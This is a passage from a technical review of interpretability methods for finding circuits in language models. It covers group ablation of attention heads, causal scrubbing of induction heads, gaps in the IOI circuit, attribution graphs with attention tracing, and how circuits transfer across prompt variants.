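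### Choosing which heads to remove together

There are more than 10³⁴ ways to choose 24 heads from 288, so researchers need a way to choose which groups to test. Gao and Gao kept the ranking from the single-head tests and ignored the threshold. A head's effect may be too small to prove anything by itself but still help place the head in the right group.

*Slaying the Hydra* provides some support for this. Vaidyanathan and colleagues developed a method that scores whole sets of heads, starting with large sets and gradually shrinking them. Across fifteen combinations of model and task, they measured how much damage removing the top-ranked heads did, giving more weight to small circuits. Their method averaged 0.65 with one setting per model, only slightly better than the 0.64 from ranking heads by their exact individual effects. On the largest model, the set-based method took about 15 minutes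 and the individual ranking took 97. The individual ranking still can't be trusted to find backups, as the IOI circuit showed.

A model's weights can also help identify these groups. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measured how closely each head's output directions in GPT-2 small match the directions later heads read from, and divided the heads into communities. One community of 30 heads contained all five known induction heads. Removing those five destroyed 60.8% of the model's ability to copy from a repeated random sequence, while removing all 30 destroyed 94.7%. Removing random sets with the same number of heads in each layer typically destroyed 1.9%. Removing any one of the other 25 heads has almost no effect, and Wang interprets them as redundant machinery. Some of them might instead supply information to the induction heads or pass on their output. This test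 can't distinguish between these explanations.

Some abilities depend heavily on a few heads. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) removed random groups of heads from models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and used regression to estimate each head's effect. Removing five heads cut performance on tasks such as mathematics by up to 60%, with little effect on unrelated tasks. But the method assumes that only a few heads matter and that their effects add up, and the regression pushes small effects towards zero. It is therefore suited to finding the strongest heads and likely to miss a large group of weak ones. Models performed poorly with only the heads it found, so much of the computation must happen outside those heads.

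### Controls for a group test

Removing many heads can damage a model whatever their role, so the test needs a comparison with random heads. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) specifies that the random set should have the same number of heads in each layer as the chosen set and share no heads with it. Layers differ in how much they affect the output, so a random set from other layers could make the chosen heads look more important than they are.

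Comparing a group of heads with random heads can overturn a claim about the group. Gao and Gao found that removing six of the heads they had named as writers had no more effect than removing six random heads from the same layers. The writers' role showed up only in a larger group, where the top twenty together carried 64% to 92% of the effect of changing an example's class.

The researcher also needs to test the group on prompts that weren't used to choose the heads. Suppose that 288 heads have no real effect, but each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02 nats. The 24 highest results will average about 0.037 nats, so those heads will seem to have a combined effect of about 0.9 nats. On new prompts, that effect should disappear. The +1.90 for Llama's brakes is convincing because it was measured on new prompts, with a 95% interval of 1.12 to 2.67. However, the new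 prompts came from the same pool of sentences as the old ones, so they are a better test of whether the result was due to chance than of whether the group has the same effect on different material. With six examples instead of twelve, removing the 20 Llama readers had no detectable effect.

A more demanding test uses a type of prompt that was not used to choose the heads. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, used four types of hint to study models that abandon a correct answer when the prompt suggests a wrong one, for example with "I think the answer is B." In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, replacing the outputs of eight heads with those they produced without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of the changed answers, against at most 8% for random sets of eight. In two models, the researchers also chose the heads without one type of hint and tested them on that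 type. The heads still reversed 60% to 98% of the changed answers.

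## Pathways the first explanation assumed away

An explanation can include all the right heads but miss some of the connections between them. Ablating whole heads won't reveal the missing connections, because each head left in the circuit keeps all its inputs, including those assumed to be irrelevant. To find these connections, researchers need a test that keeps a head but removes the inputs it supposedly doesn't use.

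### Scrubbing whatever a hypothesis calls irrelevant

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a way to test whether an explanation is missing something. The researcher first states what each important part of the model computes and which inputs it uses. The test then replaces every activation that, according to this hypothesis, could change without affecting the answer. If performance drops, the hypothesis has left something out.

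Suppose a model receives three numbers and outputs whether at least one of the first two is greater than 3. A researcher hypothesizes that component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, and component C does nothing relevant. On the input (5, 6, 7), the researcher can replace A's output with its output from a run on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 in both. C's output can come from a run on any input. Causal scrubbing makes all such replacements at once, working back from the output and choosing the other inputs at random. Like path patching, it gives each route through the model its own copy of the input. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe path patching as a simpler special case, in which the researcher specifies which routes matter but not what the components on them compute.

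Calling C irrelevant means that its output carries no useful information about this particular input. Later components may still depend on C's usual range of values, which zero ablation or mean ablation would disturb. The replacements are therefore real activations from other inputs, which preserve that range and break only the link with the current input.

A good score doesn't prove the hypothesis, and a vague hypothesis can easily score well. If the researcher declares every connection important, the test replaces nothing and the hypothesis gets a perfect score.

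### Testing the standard account of induction heads

Redwood Research applied the test to induction heads, the type of head that helps GPT-2 small notice the repeated name in the IOI task. The model had two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", an induction head helps a model predict "athan", because "athan" followed "N" earlier. The standard account makes a claim about each of the head's three inputs:

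- The key at "athan" depends only on a previous-token head in the first layer, which has recorded there that the token before was "N".
- The query at the second "N" depends only on that token.
- The value at "athan" depends only on the token "athan", which the head copies.

The researchers measured the model's loss, which is lower when it predicts the next token better, at places in ordinary text where induction tends to help. The intact model's loss was 0.160. When they replaced the outputs of the two induction heads, 1.5 and 1.6, with their outputs on other texts, it rose to 0.213. The difference of 0.053 is what the induction heads contribute, and a hypothesis scores the share of it that survives scrubbing. For a scrubbed loss of L,

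score = (0.213 − L) / 0.053

The standard account scored 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. The researchers then refined it step by step.

| What the induction heads are allowed to use | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the inputs in the standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also the first-layer heads, with typical attention | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
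| Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also the real attention of four first-layer heads | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| As in the third row, with a simple rule for three of those heads | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The first three columns come from scrubbing one input and leaving the other two intact. In every row, the product of these three scores is within two percentage points of the combined score. For the standard account, the product is 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36. An analyst who checks only one connection at a time will therefore overrate the explanation, though the separate scores do show which part is weakest, in this case the queries.

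### The missing routes

The first improvement came from heads that attend largely to the current token. Such a head outputs a fixed transformation of that token, which an induction head can learn to read along with the original. The researchers therefore let all the first-layer heads contribute, but took their attention patterns from an unrelated text so that only their typical attention could help. This raised the score from 35% to 62%.

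The researchers also suspected that induction heads match more than one token. If a text contains X A B and later X A, both X and A are evidence that B comes next. Letting the queries and keys depend on the current token and the two before it raised the score to 76%.

The next gap was a side effect of the test. Heads 0.2 and 0.5, and to some extent 0.1, attend to every copy of the current token. At the last "Democratic" in a passage, for example, head 0.2 attends to all the earlier ones too. In the first layer of this model, every copy of a token has the same value vector v. Because the attention weights add up to one, the head's output is

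W × Σ A(i, j) v = W × v

which is what it would be if the head attended only to the current token. But an attention pattern taken from another text points the head at unrelated words and destroys this output. When the researchers let these three heads and the previous-token head run normally, the score rose to 91%.

This version fits better but explains less, because it allows the four heads to use anything in the text. The researchers therefore replaced it with the more specific claim that heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 behave as if they attended only to the current token. The queries still scored 97%, so the claim is nearly right. The combined score fell to 86%, mainly because the new version again used only the previous-token head's typical attention when computing the keys.

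That head doesn't always attend to the previous token. In "I've", for example, it skips the apostrophe and attends to "I". It also behaves unusually after quotation marks and after "a" or "an", and when the current token is a full stop or "to". A crude rule that separated these cases from the rest raised the score for the keys to 94% and the combined score to 89%. The versions at 86% and 89% are better explanations than the one at 91% because they describe what the heads do.

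### A second job for an induction head

In 2023, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used path patching to test the same account in a model of the same design. Their four versions explained 28.2%, 48.6%, 55.2% and 73.5% of the induction heads' effect. The first three follow much the same sequence as before: the standard account, then attention to the current token, then a window of three tokens.

The percentages are lower partly because the test was stricter. It covered all tokens in ordinary text, including those where induction doesn't help, and it averaged the absolute change in loss at each token. Redwood Research compared average losses, so tokens that the scrubbed model predicted better than the original could offset tokens it predicted worse.

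The last improvement came from looking at individual tokens. The third version often did badly on names such as "Newport" that had already appeared in the text. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concluded that head 1.5 also does something they call parroting, in which it attends to earlier tokens of a kind that tends to recur, whatever came before them, and makes them more likely to be predicted again. The third version left 24% of the effect unexplained on tokens where induction helps, and 54% on tokens where it helps to copy any earlier word. Adding the routes needed for parroting raised the share explained overall from 55.2% to 73.5%. These percentages deserve some caution, because the losses that the paper lists for the third version imply that it explained 44% overall, not 55.2%.

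An analyst studying any circuit can look at the tokens on which the scrubbed model does worst. These are often a better guide to the missing pathway than the average score.

Neither test can show that an explanation is complete, and neither can a faithfulness score, because a hypothesis can omit redundant routes and still score perfectly. Finding those routes requires the searches for backups and OR gates.

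### The IOI circuit under the same test

One of the researchers behind the IOI study later applied causal scrubbing to the published circuit, using 100 prompts. Routes outside the circuit received their input from a sentence with the same template but different names.

The first experiment kept the circuit's heads, with their queries, keys, values and token positions connected as in the published diagram, and let every MLP along these routes work normally. The logit difference was 1.85, about half that of the intact model. The second experiment kept only the direct connections between heads inside the circuit, but allowed any route from the text to the inputs where the circuit begins. The logit difference fell to 0.83, or 22% of the intact model's.

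The results varied greatly between prompts. In the first experiment, the standard deviation was 2.13, larger than the mean. If the values were roughly normally distributed, the scrubbed model would have preferred the wrong name on about a fifth of the prompts, compared with 0.7% for the intact model. The researcher reported the same standard deviation for the second experiment but gave the spreads as 57% and 64% of the original logit difference, so one of these figures is probably wrong. With 100 prompts and a standard deviation of 2.13, the standard error of the mean is only about 0.2, so chance can't explain the drop from 3.56. The researcher didn't know what caused the variation but suspected that different names activate different structures in the model.

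These scores are far below the 87% faithfulness that Wang and colleagues reported. One reason is that resampling did more damage here than mean ablation. The other is that the original test removed whole heads rather than individual connections. The name movers, for example, could still read what the induction heads had written at the second "John", although the circuit diagram has no such connection. The 87% therefore includes contributions from routes outside the published explanation.

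The researcher's best guess was that the circuit is still one of the best small sets of paths for explaining the behaviour, but that many more paths matter and nobody has a short way to describe them. The result made the researcher less confident in the explanation but did not cast serious doubt on the paper's claims. That seems right for the main steps, which other experiments support, but the circuit is far from a complete wiring diagram.

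### The MLPs that the study set aside

The first scrubbing experiment left the MLPs intact because the original study had not tried to explain them, though Wang and colleagues did test them briefly. Only the first MLP mattered much when removed by itself, but removing the other eleven together reduced performance about as much. Removing those eleven lowered the logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1, so the model favoured "John".

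This resembles the large groups of weak heads in the labelling task, where single ablations also suggested that the heads mattered little. However, replacing eleven layers at once puts a model in a very unusual state, and Wang and colleagues had no comparison to show how much of the damage was specific to this task. The fall from 50% to 22% between the two scrubbing experiments is better evidence that the MLPs between the heads carry some of the signal, although the second experiment also changed which routes from the text were allowed.

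The first MLP probably has a more general role. When Wang and colleagues tested whether the name movers copy names, they used the residual stream after the first MLP as input to those heads. The second scrubbing experiment also routed the name movers' keys and values through that MLP. Both choices treat the MLP as part of how the model initially represents a word. If that is correct, removing it would hurt performance on almost any task, and a circuit diagram could include it as part of the input.

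### Retracing the circuit without ablation

Wang and colleagues also traced only one side of the name movers' attention, following the queries back from the last token but not the keys at "Mary". Franco and Crovella (2024) traced both sides in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*.

Before a head converts its scores into attention weights, the score that token i gives token j is xᵢᵀ Ω xⱼ, where xᵢ and xⱼ are the residual streams at the two tokens and Ω combines the head's query and key matrices. A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits Ω into separate terms, 64 for each head in GPT-2 small:

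score = Σ σₖ (xᵢ · uₖ)(vₖ · xⱼ)

Each term is the strength of direction uₖ at token i times the strength of direction vₖ at token j, weighted by σₖ. Usually 20 terms or fewer, and often only two or three, produce nearly the whole score. Franco and Crovella then measured how much each earlier head had written along those directions. This takes one ordinary run of the model, with no ablation for other heads to compensate for.

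Starting from the three name movers and using 256 IOI prompts, Franco and Crovella found that the signals that make the name movers attend to "Mary" enter the residual stream very early in the model. They also found active heads missing from the published account. Head 2.8 attends to the verb, such as "gave", and feeds previous-token head 4.11 and S-inhibition head 8.6. Head 4.3 attends to the final preposition and the word before it. The model did worse on the task when they removed the signals that either head 0.9 or head 0.11 sends to later heads, and worse still when they removed both sets.

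Leaving these heads out of the original circuit may not have been a mistake. Wang and colleagues' three-name comparison sentences keep the verb in the same place, so a head that only tracks the verb would produce much the same output in both runs, and patching it would change little. Head 2.8 may therefore do something necessary for the task that this comparison can't detect. Whether it belongs in the circuit depends on whether the circuit should explain only the choice between the two names or everything that makes the choice possible.

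Some of the extra heads may also be false positives. When Franco and Crovella kept only the most frequent connections, 52% of the heads in their trace were on the published list, and the trace recovered 69% of that list. They admit their rule for separating signal from noise may be too permissive.

A different method gives a different set of extra heads. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) splits a head's output into its average over three-name sentences and its deviation from that average, then calculates how much the deviation contributes to later components. At the second "John", this method picked out three of the four known induction heads, and 5.10 instead of the fourth, 6.9. At "went", it found the two known previous-token heads and several heads that the original analysis doesn't account for. It also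 identified backups 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10 without removing the name movers.

The two methods disagree even about well-established heads. Head 8.6 is the most prominent S-inhibition head in Franco and Crovella's trace, but Hsu and colleagues list only the other three. An extra head found by one tracing method is therefore best treated as a candidate until an intervention confirms it.

Researchers usually grade these methods by how well they recover published circuits, which also discourages such discoveries. Hsu and colleagues report an average ROC-AUC of 97% on three tasks, but this measure counts a head missing from the published circuit as a mistake even if it belongs there. Their reference list for IOI also has head 11.0 where Wang and colleagues have the negative name mover 11.10.

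Retracing a circuit can also change researchers' view of what a known connection carries. Wang and colleagues guessed that the position signal from the S-inhibition heads encodes the distance between the two occurrences of the repeated name. As evidence, they replaced the heads' outputs with those from sentences with a longer opening, and the logit difference barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57. Researchers who split the attention layers' outputs into learned features later concluded that the model tracks whether a name comes before or after "and". Adding text at the start of a sentence changes neither the distance between the occurrences nor the order around "and", so the original test couldn't distinguish between the two explanations.

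### What fixed attention leaves out of feature graphs

Circuits made of features also have gaps. In *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper from the AI company Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues replace a model's MLPs with a separately trained network whose features imitate the MLPs' outputs. For any prompt, they can then draw an attribution graph showing how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer.

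Fixing each attention head's weights at what they were on that prompt makes these contributions add up. Each head's output is then a weighted sum of value vectors, and the graph can trace each vector back to earlier features. But because the graph takes the attention weights as given, it shows what a head moved but not why the head attended to that token.

In one of their own examples, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has clear routes to the answer from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but shows almost no influence from "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" matters mainly by affecting where heads attend, an effect the graph leaves out.

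The features also imitate the MLPs imperfectly. When features replaced the MLPs in an 18-layer test model, its top prediction matched the original model's on 50% of the prompts tested. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest cases. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add the missing part back as an error node. If an MLP's output should raise a later feature by 5 and the features account for only 4, the error node supplies the remaining 1.

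With the errors added, the graph reproduces the model's output exactly. This isn't evidence that the graph is complete, because an error node has no incoming edges. The graph shows where the missing 1 goes but not what produced it. The features may also work differently from the original MLPs despite the match, so the researchers check their graphs by changing features and seeing whether the model responds as predicted. The responses mostly agreed with the graphs.

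The graphs people read are smaller still. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graphs. Pruning with their default settings cuts the number of nodes to about a tenth, but loses 20% of the behaviour that the full graph explained.

### Adding the reasons for attention

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) addressed the attention problem in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They note that the missing information had made the graphs useless on many prompts. For example, Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph had a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, but it didn't show why the model had attended to that word rather than another.

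Their method splits an attention score much as Franco and Crovella's does, except that it divides up the residual streams instead of the matrix. If the stream at token i is a sum of features fₐ and the stream at token j is a sum of features g_b, then

score = Σₐ Σ_b fₐᵀ Ω g_b

plus terms for biases and reconstruction errors. Each term pairs one feature at the attending token with one at the token it attends to, and the largest terms show what the head was looking for. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge in the graph.

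Those contributions are hard to calculate when two features are many layers apart, because the number of chains of heads between them grows exponentially with the distance. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by learning features of the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. But contributions through the MLPs are then no longer linear, and an explanation may hold only for the prompt that produced it.

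In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads that carry "Sally" to the answer attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the feature for names of aunts and uncles, only in the part of these heads that determines attention, the model predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally". With "Aunt Mary Sue" in place of "Aunt Sally", they found two separate matches. One pairs "Mary" with the token that follows an earlier "Mary", as in the standard account of induction. The other pairs features for the names of aunts and uncles at both tokens. The standard account therefore describes one of several parallel interactions in this model.

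Self-repair also affected the experiment. The researchers had to change between 3% and 10% of the model's heads to get the effect. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many. They suspect that when some heads stop attending to "Sally", later heads start attending to it. An analyst who tests an attention pathway by changing one or two heads could therefore wrongly conclude that the pathway doesn't matter.

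The method also fills a gap in the explanation of a multiple-choice example, where the model has to say when the Second World War ended and option B is 1945. The earlier graph showed only that "B" in the question led to "B" in the answer. With the new analysis, the researchers found that the heads carrying this information attend to tokens with a feature for correct answers. When they weakened that feature on option B and added it to another option, the model's answer changed.

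Part of the computation is still missing. An attention weight depends on the scores of all the tokens, not just the one the head attends to most. If two tokens score 2 and 0, the first gets 88% of the attention. If the second token's score rises to 2, the first gets only 50%, although its own score hasn't changed. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the scores for every token, but they have no automatic way to identify which scores matter because they are low. They also left out information about position, which the model would need if the text mentioned two aunts.

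Researchers were still developing tools for this in 2026. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) write that the field lacks ways to explain why a model attends to a particular token, and propose another method of splitting queries and keys into interpretable parts. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) use a single run of the original model to trace the signals that cause each head to attend where it does. They don't replace any part of the model, so their circuits have none of the error nodes found in attribution graphs.

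## Prompts the first study did not include

A search can find only the components the model uses on the prompts the researcher supplies. Suppose a model relies on head A for one sentence pattern and on head B for another. A search on the first pattern finds A and misses B. A search on a mix of both patterns may still miss B. If B adds 1.0 to the logit difference on a tenth of the prompts and nothing on the rest, its average effect is 0.1, which can fall below the threshold for keeping a head.

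New prompts can greatly enlarge a circuit. Gao and Gao, for example, added 110 heads when they tested real words as labels. But a search on new prompts nearly always finds some new edges, and some of these only belong to alternative routes that work as well as those already found.

### When both names repeat

The algorithm that Wang and colleagues attribute to the IOI circuit discards every repeated name, so if "Mary" and "John" both occur twice, no name remains. They exploited this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before "John gave a bottle of milk to". As a control, they inserted a sentence that repeated "John" instead.

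| Inserted sentence | Logit difference | Prompts on which the wrong name scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| Repeats "John" | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| Repeats "Mary" | 1.23 | 23.4% |

The control shows that the extra sentence does not by itself weaken the preference for "Mary". Repeating "Mary" does weaken it, as expected from the algorithm, but GPT-2 small still makes "Mary" more probable than "John" on more than three quarters of these prompts. A difference of 1.23 makes "Mary" about 3.4 times as probable as "John". The algorithm would favor neither name, so something in the model must distinguish the two repeated names.

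Wang and colleagues found that on these prompts the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from a repeated name, attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". The published diagram has no connection from a second "Mary" because the original prompts never contain one. The researchers say they don't fully understand what happens here and left it for later work.

A small, preliminary test gives a partial answer. It compares 128 pairs of prompts in which John and Mary go to either "Mary Park" or "Cedar Park". Repeating "Mary" in the park's name lowers the logit difference by only 0.23 on average, and lowers the share of prompts on which the right name has the higher logit from 95.4% to 94.5%. The duplicate-token heads detect the repetition, giving the first "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.53 to 0.57, but the S-inhibition heads mostly still attend to the second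 "John". So detecting a repeated name isn't enough to suppress it, and which repeated name is suppressed seems to depend on where the S-inhibition heads attend. This explanation rests only on attention patterns, and nobody has yet intervened on the heads to confirm it. It is also unclear why repeating "Mary" does so much less harm in a park's name than as the subject of its own sentence.

Running the published circuit by itself on such prompts could give a misleading result. The circuit specifies token positions as well as heads, and it includes the duplicate-token heads only at the second "John". Ablating everything else therefore removes the signal that "Mary" is also repeated. The circuit could then choose "Mary" easily, perhaps more reliably than the full model, because only the full model has to resolve the conflict between two repeated names.

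### Failures that an average hides

Even for prompts of the original kind, the average hides some failures. GPT-2 small gives the wrong name a higher logit on about 125,000 (1.348%) of the roughly 9 million sentences built from the study's names, places and objects with the repeated name first. These failures are not spread evenly. When "Lisa" is the repeated name and "Katie" is the right answer, the mean logit difference is 0.02 with a standard deviation of 1.19, so the model does little better than chance. When "Lisa" is paired with other names, the mean is 1.82. The larger GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large fail on only 0.044% and 0.064% of the sentences.

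These are the model's failures, so they don't prove that the circuit lacks anything, but they do suggest where to compare the circuit with the model. If the circuit picks "Katie" where the model picks "Lisa", then some component outside the circuit is pushing towards "Lisa".

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) finds that the IOI circuit and the full model can give very different outputs on ordinary IOI sentences. On the worst sentences, the disagreement is much larger than average. Some of these sentences share a theme, such as a romantic setting, while others have no obvious pattern. A researcher choosing which prompts to add could start with them, because a missing component is most likely to matter where the circuit and the model disagree.

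### Separate circuits for separate templates

The IOI templates put the correct answer either first or second of the two names. It is the first name (Mary) in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and the second (Kelly) in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Franco and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each prompt, using both orders and fifteen wordings, and grouped the circuits by similarity.

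In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into two groups by the order of the names, and the wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, they split into more groups, according to the wording. A single circuit averaged over all the prompts would hide both patterns.

The name mover 9.9 works in both of GPT-2 small's groups, but different signals determine where it attends. When the answer comes second, four heads mark "Kelly" with a feature that Franco and colleagues describe as the second item in a parallel pair. Head 8.6 writes the same feature at the last token, and 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the two match. When the answer comes first, that feature can't identify it, and the model relies on more general cues about sentence structure. This fits the later finding that the position signal tracks whether a name comes before or after "and". A language model wrote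 the feature descriptions, which Franco and colleagues treat as suggestive, but the difference between the signals doesn't depend on them.

An explanation can therefore hold for only one kind of prompt even when its list of heads is right for both. The researchers also found that mGPT, a multilingual model, used many of the same components but partly different signals for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts.

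In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) are more pessimistic, arguing that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be out of reach because people can phrase the task in countless ways. They extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that require GPT-2 small to make a verb agree with its subject, such as "The book on the table". The prompt templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within a group but shared almost no edges across groups.

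The overlap within each group makes it unlikely that the split is only noise. But two circuits can share few edges and still do the same thing, so low overlap doesn't establish that the model uses two mechanisms.

A circuit can score high on faithfulness and still combine separate mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, studied two unrelated tasks in Llama 3.1 8B: adding numbers, and recalling which object is in which box. On a scale where 1 means matching the full model, the addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the boxes, while the box circuit scored 0.60 on the boxes and 0.12 on addition. A search on an equal mixture of both tasks returned one circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. Of its edges, 28% were in both of the separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55%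 only in the box circuit. Adding more varied prompts to a single search can therefore produce a more complete list of components without showing that they belong to different mechanisms.

### Seventy-five circuits for one task

Before interpreting a difference between circuits, a researcher needs to know how much circuits differ when nothing important has changed. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) provides one baseline. In one test with the model Qwen2.5-7B, the circuits found before and after a rewording of the instructions shared 74.9% of their edges. Circuits found on two halves of the same data shared 65% to 70%, so the rewording changed the circuit no more than a new sample of prompts would have.

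Bayat Makou and colleagues examined the problem in more depth with a copying task. A model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated tokens, then A B C, and has to predict D. The rule is the same whatever the tokens are, so the researchers varied only how common the tokens were in the models' training data. They tested four frequency bands and a control condition that sampled tokens in proportion to their frequency. For each of these five conditions, they drew three fresh sets of prompts and ran the greedy search ACDC on each set. Repeating this for five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, gave 75 circuits.

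The circuits looked specialised. Those from the same band overlapped more than those from different bands, and in the larger models relatively few edges appeared in every condition. Overlap here is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. However, the researchers also ran a transfer test, in which they measured the accuracy of a circuit found on one band on prompts from the others, and the results suggested otherwise.

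| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy, own band | Accuracy, other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Most of the variation in circuit structure also appears between repeated runs on the same band. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of edges recurred in all three runs, yet a circuit found in one run was as accurate on another run's prompts as on its own. A slight change in the prompts can change which of several workable routes a greedy search keeps.

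Keeping only the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuit's performance in all four models above 70 million parameters. Requiring an edge to appear in all five was too strict. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges that met this requirement had only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also added each band's remaining edges to this strict core. In Pythia-1.4B, the added edges helped the other bands nearly as much as their own. Accuracy rose by 0.756 on the band that the edges came from and by 0.733 on the others, compared with 0.010 for the same number of random edges. The added set probably contained everything outside the strict core, although the paper describes it as only the edges unique to one band. The gains equal the whole gap between the strict core and the full circuit, and the paper reports elsewhere that edges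 unique to one band close almost none of that gap.

To check whether the test could have missed a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt indicated whether to copy from earlier in the text or answer from a memorised table. In six models, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the table on MLPs. Circuits for the same rule had an accuracy of 0.999 on each other's prompts, compared with 0.577 for circuits for different rules. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are as distinct as these.

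The averages in the table hide one imbalance. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on rarer tokens were 92.1% accurate on common ones, but circuits found on common tokens were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to circuit size, since circuits from the rarest band kept 3.2% of the model's edges and those from the most common band kept 2.5%. That may well be right, but it means the smaller circuits left out edges that rarer tokens need, so they are incomplete for those prompts even if no separate mechanism is involved.

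A shorter version of the experiment, using subject–verb agreement, gave much the same result, though the imbalance between rare and common words reversed in four of the five models. Both experiments varied only word frequency, which doesn't change the steps the task requires. The finding may not hold for changes in grammar or word order, which may require different steps.

### Testing only the selected edges

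The way a researcher tests a circuit can hide the fact that it is incomplete. Suppose a search selects two of a head's fifty outgoing edges. An edge-level test keeps those two and replaces what the head sends along the other forty-eight. A source-level test keeps all fifty, because the head is the source of at least one selected edge. If the search missed an important edge from that head, the source-level test keeps that edge anyway and so doesn't reveal the omission.

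The strict core in Pythia-1.4B was about 12% accurate in the edge-level test and 97% accurate in the source-level test, a gap of 85 percentage points. In the smallest model, the gap was 22 points. In a transfer test, source-level testing makes any circuit seem to work on any prompt. The IOI circuit's 87% faithfulness score has a similar weakness because it came from ablating whole heads.

Edge-level tests can also miss differences between kinds of prompt. ACDC keeps or removes each edge at all token positions at once, so a circuit includes an edge everywhere even if two kinds of prompt use it at different positions. An edge carries whatever the earlier component writes. If head 9.9 in GPT-2 small receives different signals along the same edges on two kinds of prompt, the circuit will transfer perfectly and the researcher will see no difference.

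### When a circuit fails on a new variant

Rai and colleagues applied the transfer test to changes that might alter the computation. They wrote variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, the complexity or the subject matter. In one IOI variant, they used sentences with three people instead of two. They then took two variants at a time and tested each one's circuit on the other's prompts. They counted a failure only if the transferred circuit did worse than the variant's own circuit by more than the random variation in the scores.

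Of 136 pairs of variants in three models, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one and 7 in neither. IOI did worse than average, with only 3 of its 21 pairs transferring in both directions and none of the 7 in GPT-2 small. All the circuits had about the same number of edges, so a difference in circuit size can't explain these failures, as it could for the imbalance in Pythia-1.4B.

The edge overlap would not have predicted these results. Its median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one, and 0.45 for pairs that failed in both.

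A one-way failure usually means that one kind of prompt needs components that the other doesn't. In the task with boxes, the circuit for recalling the first object scored 0.93 on questions about that object and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) reports a related imbalance, in which models that don't engage their circuit for sums written in digits almost always fail on sums written in words, but engaging it doesn't guarantee success. The circuit for digits therefore seems to be necessary but not sufficient for sums in words.

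Some circuits do generalise well. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes a circuit that makes verbs agree with their subjects. It also works with new nouns, new verbs and most changes to the sentence, but not when an adverb comes before the verb. Its activations could also be moved between templates, except from the simplest template to the others. A circuit found only on the simplest sentences is therefore a risky starting point.

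### Telling a missing mechanism from an interchangeable route

To compare an old set of prompts with a new one, a researcher should first extract several circuits of about the same size from each, using fresh samples. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three extractions, or five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping the edges that recur in most of them. This takes a lot of computing time, about 736 GPU hours for their 75 circuits. The researcher then runs the old and new circuits on the same held-out prompts, keeping only each circuit's selected edges.

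| Result of the transfer test | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|
| Each circuit does as well as the other on both sets of prompts | The circuits use interchangeable routes |
| The old circuit fails on the new prompts, but the new one works on both | The old circuit lacks something that the new prompts need |
| Each circuit fails on the other's prompts | The two sets of prompts rely on different mechanisms |

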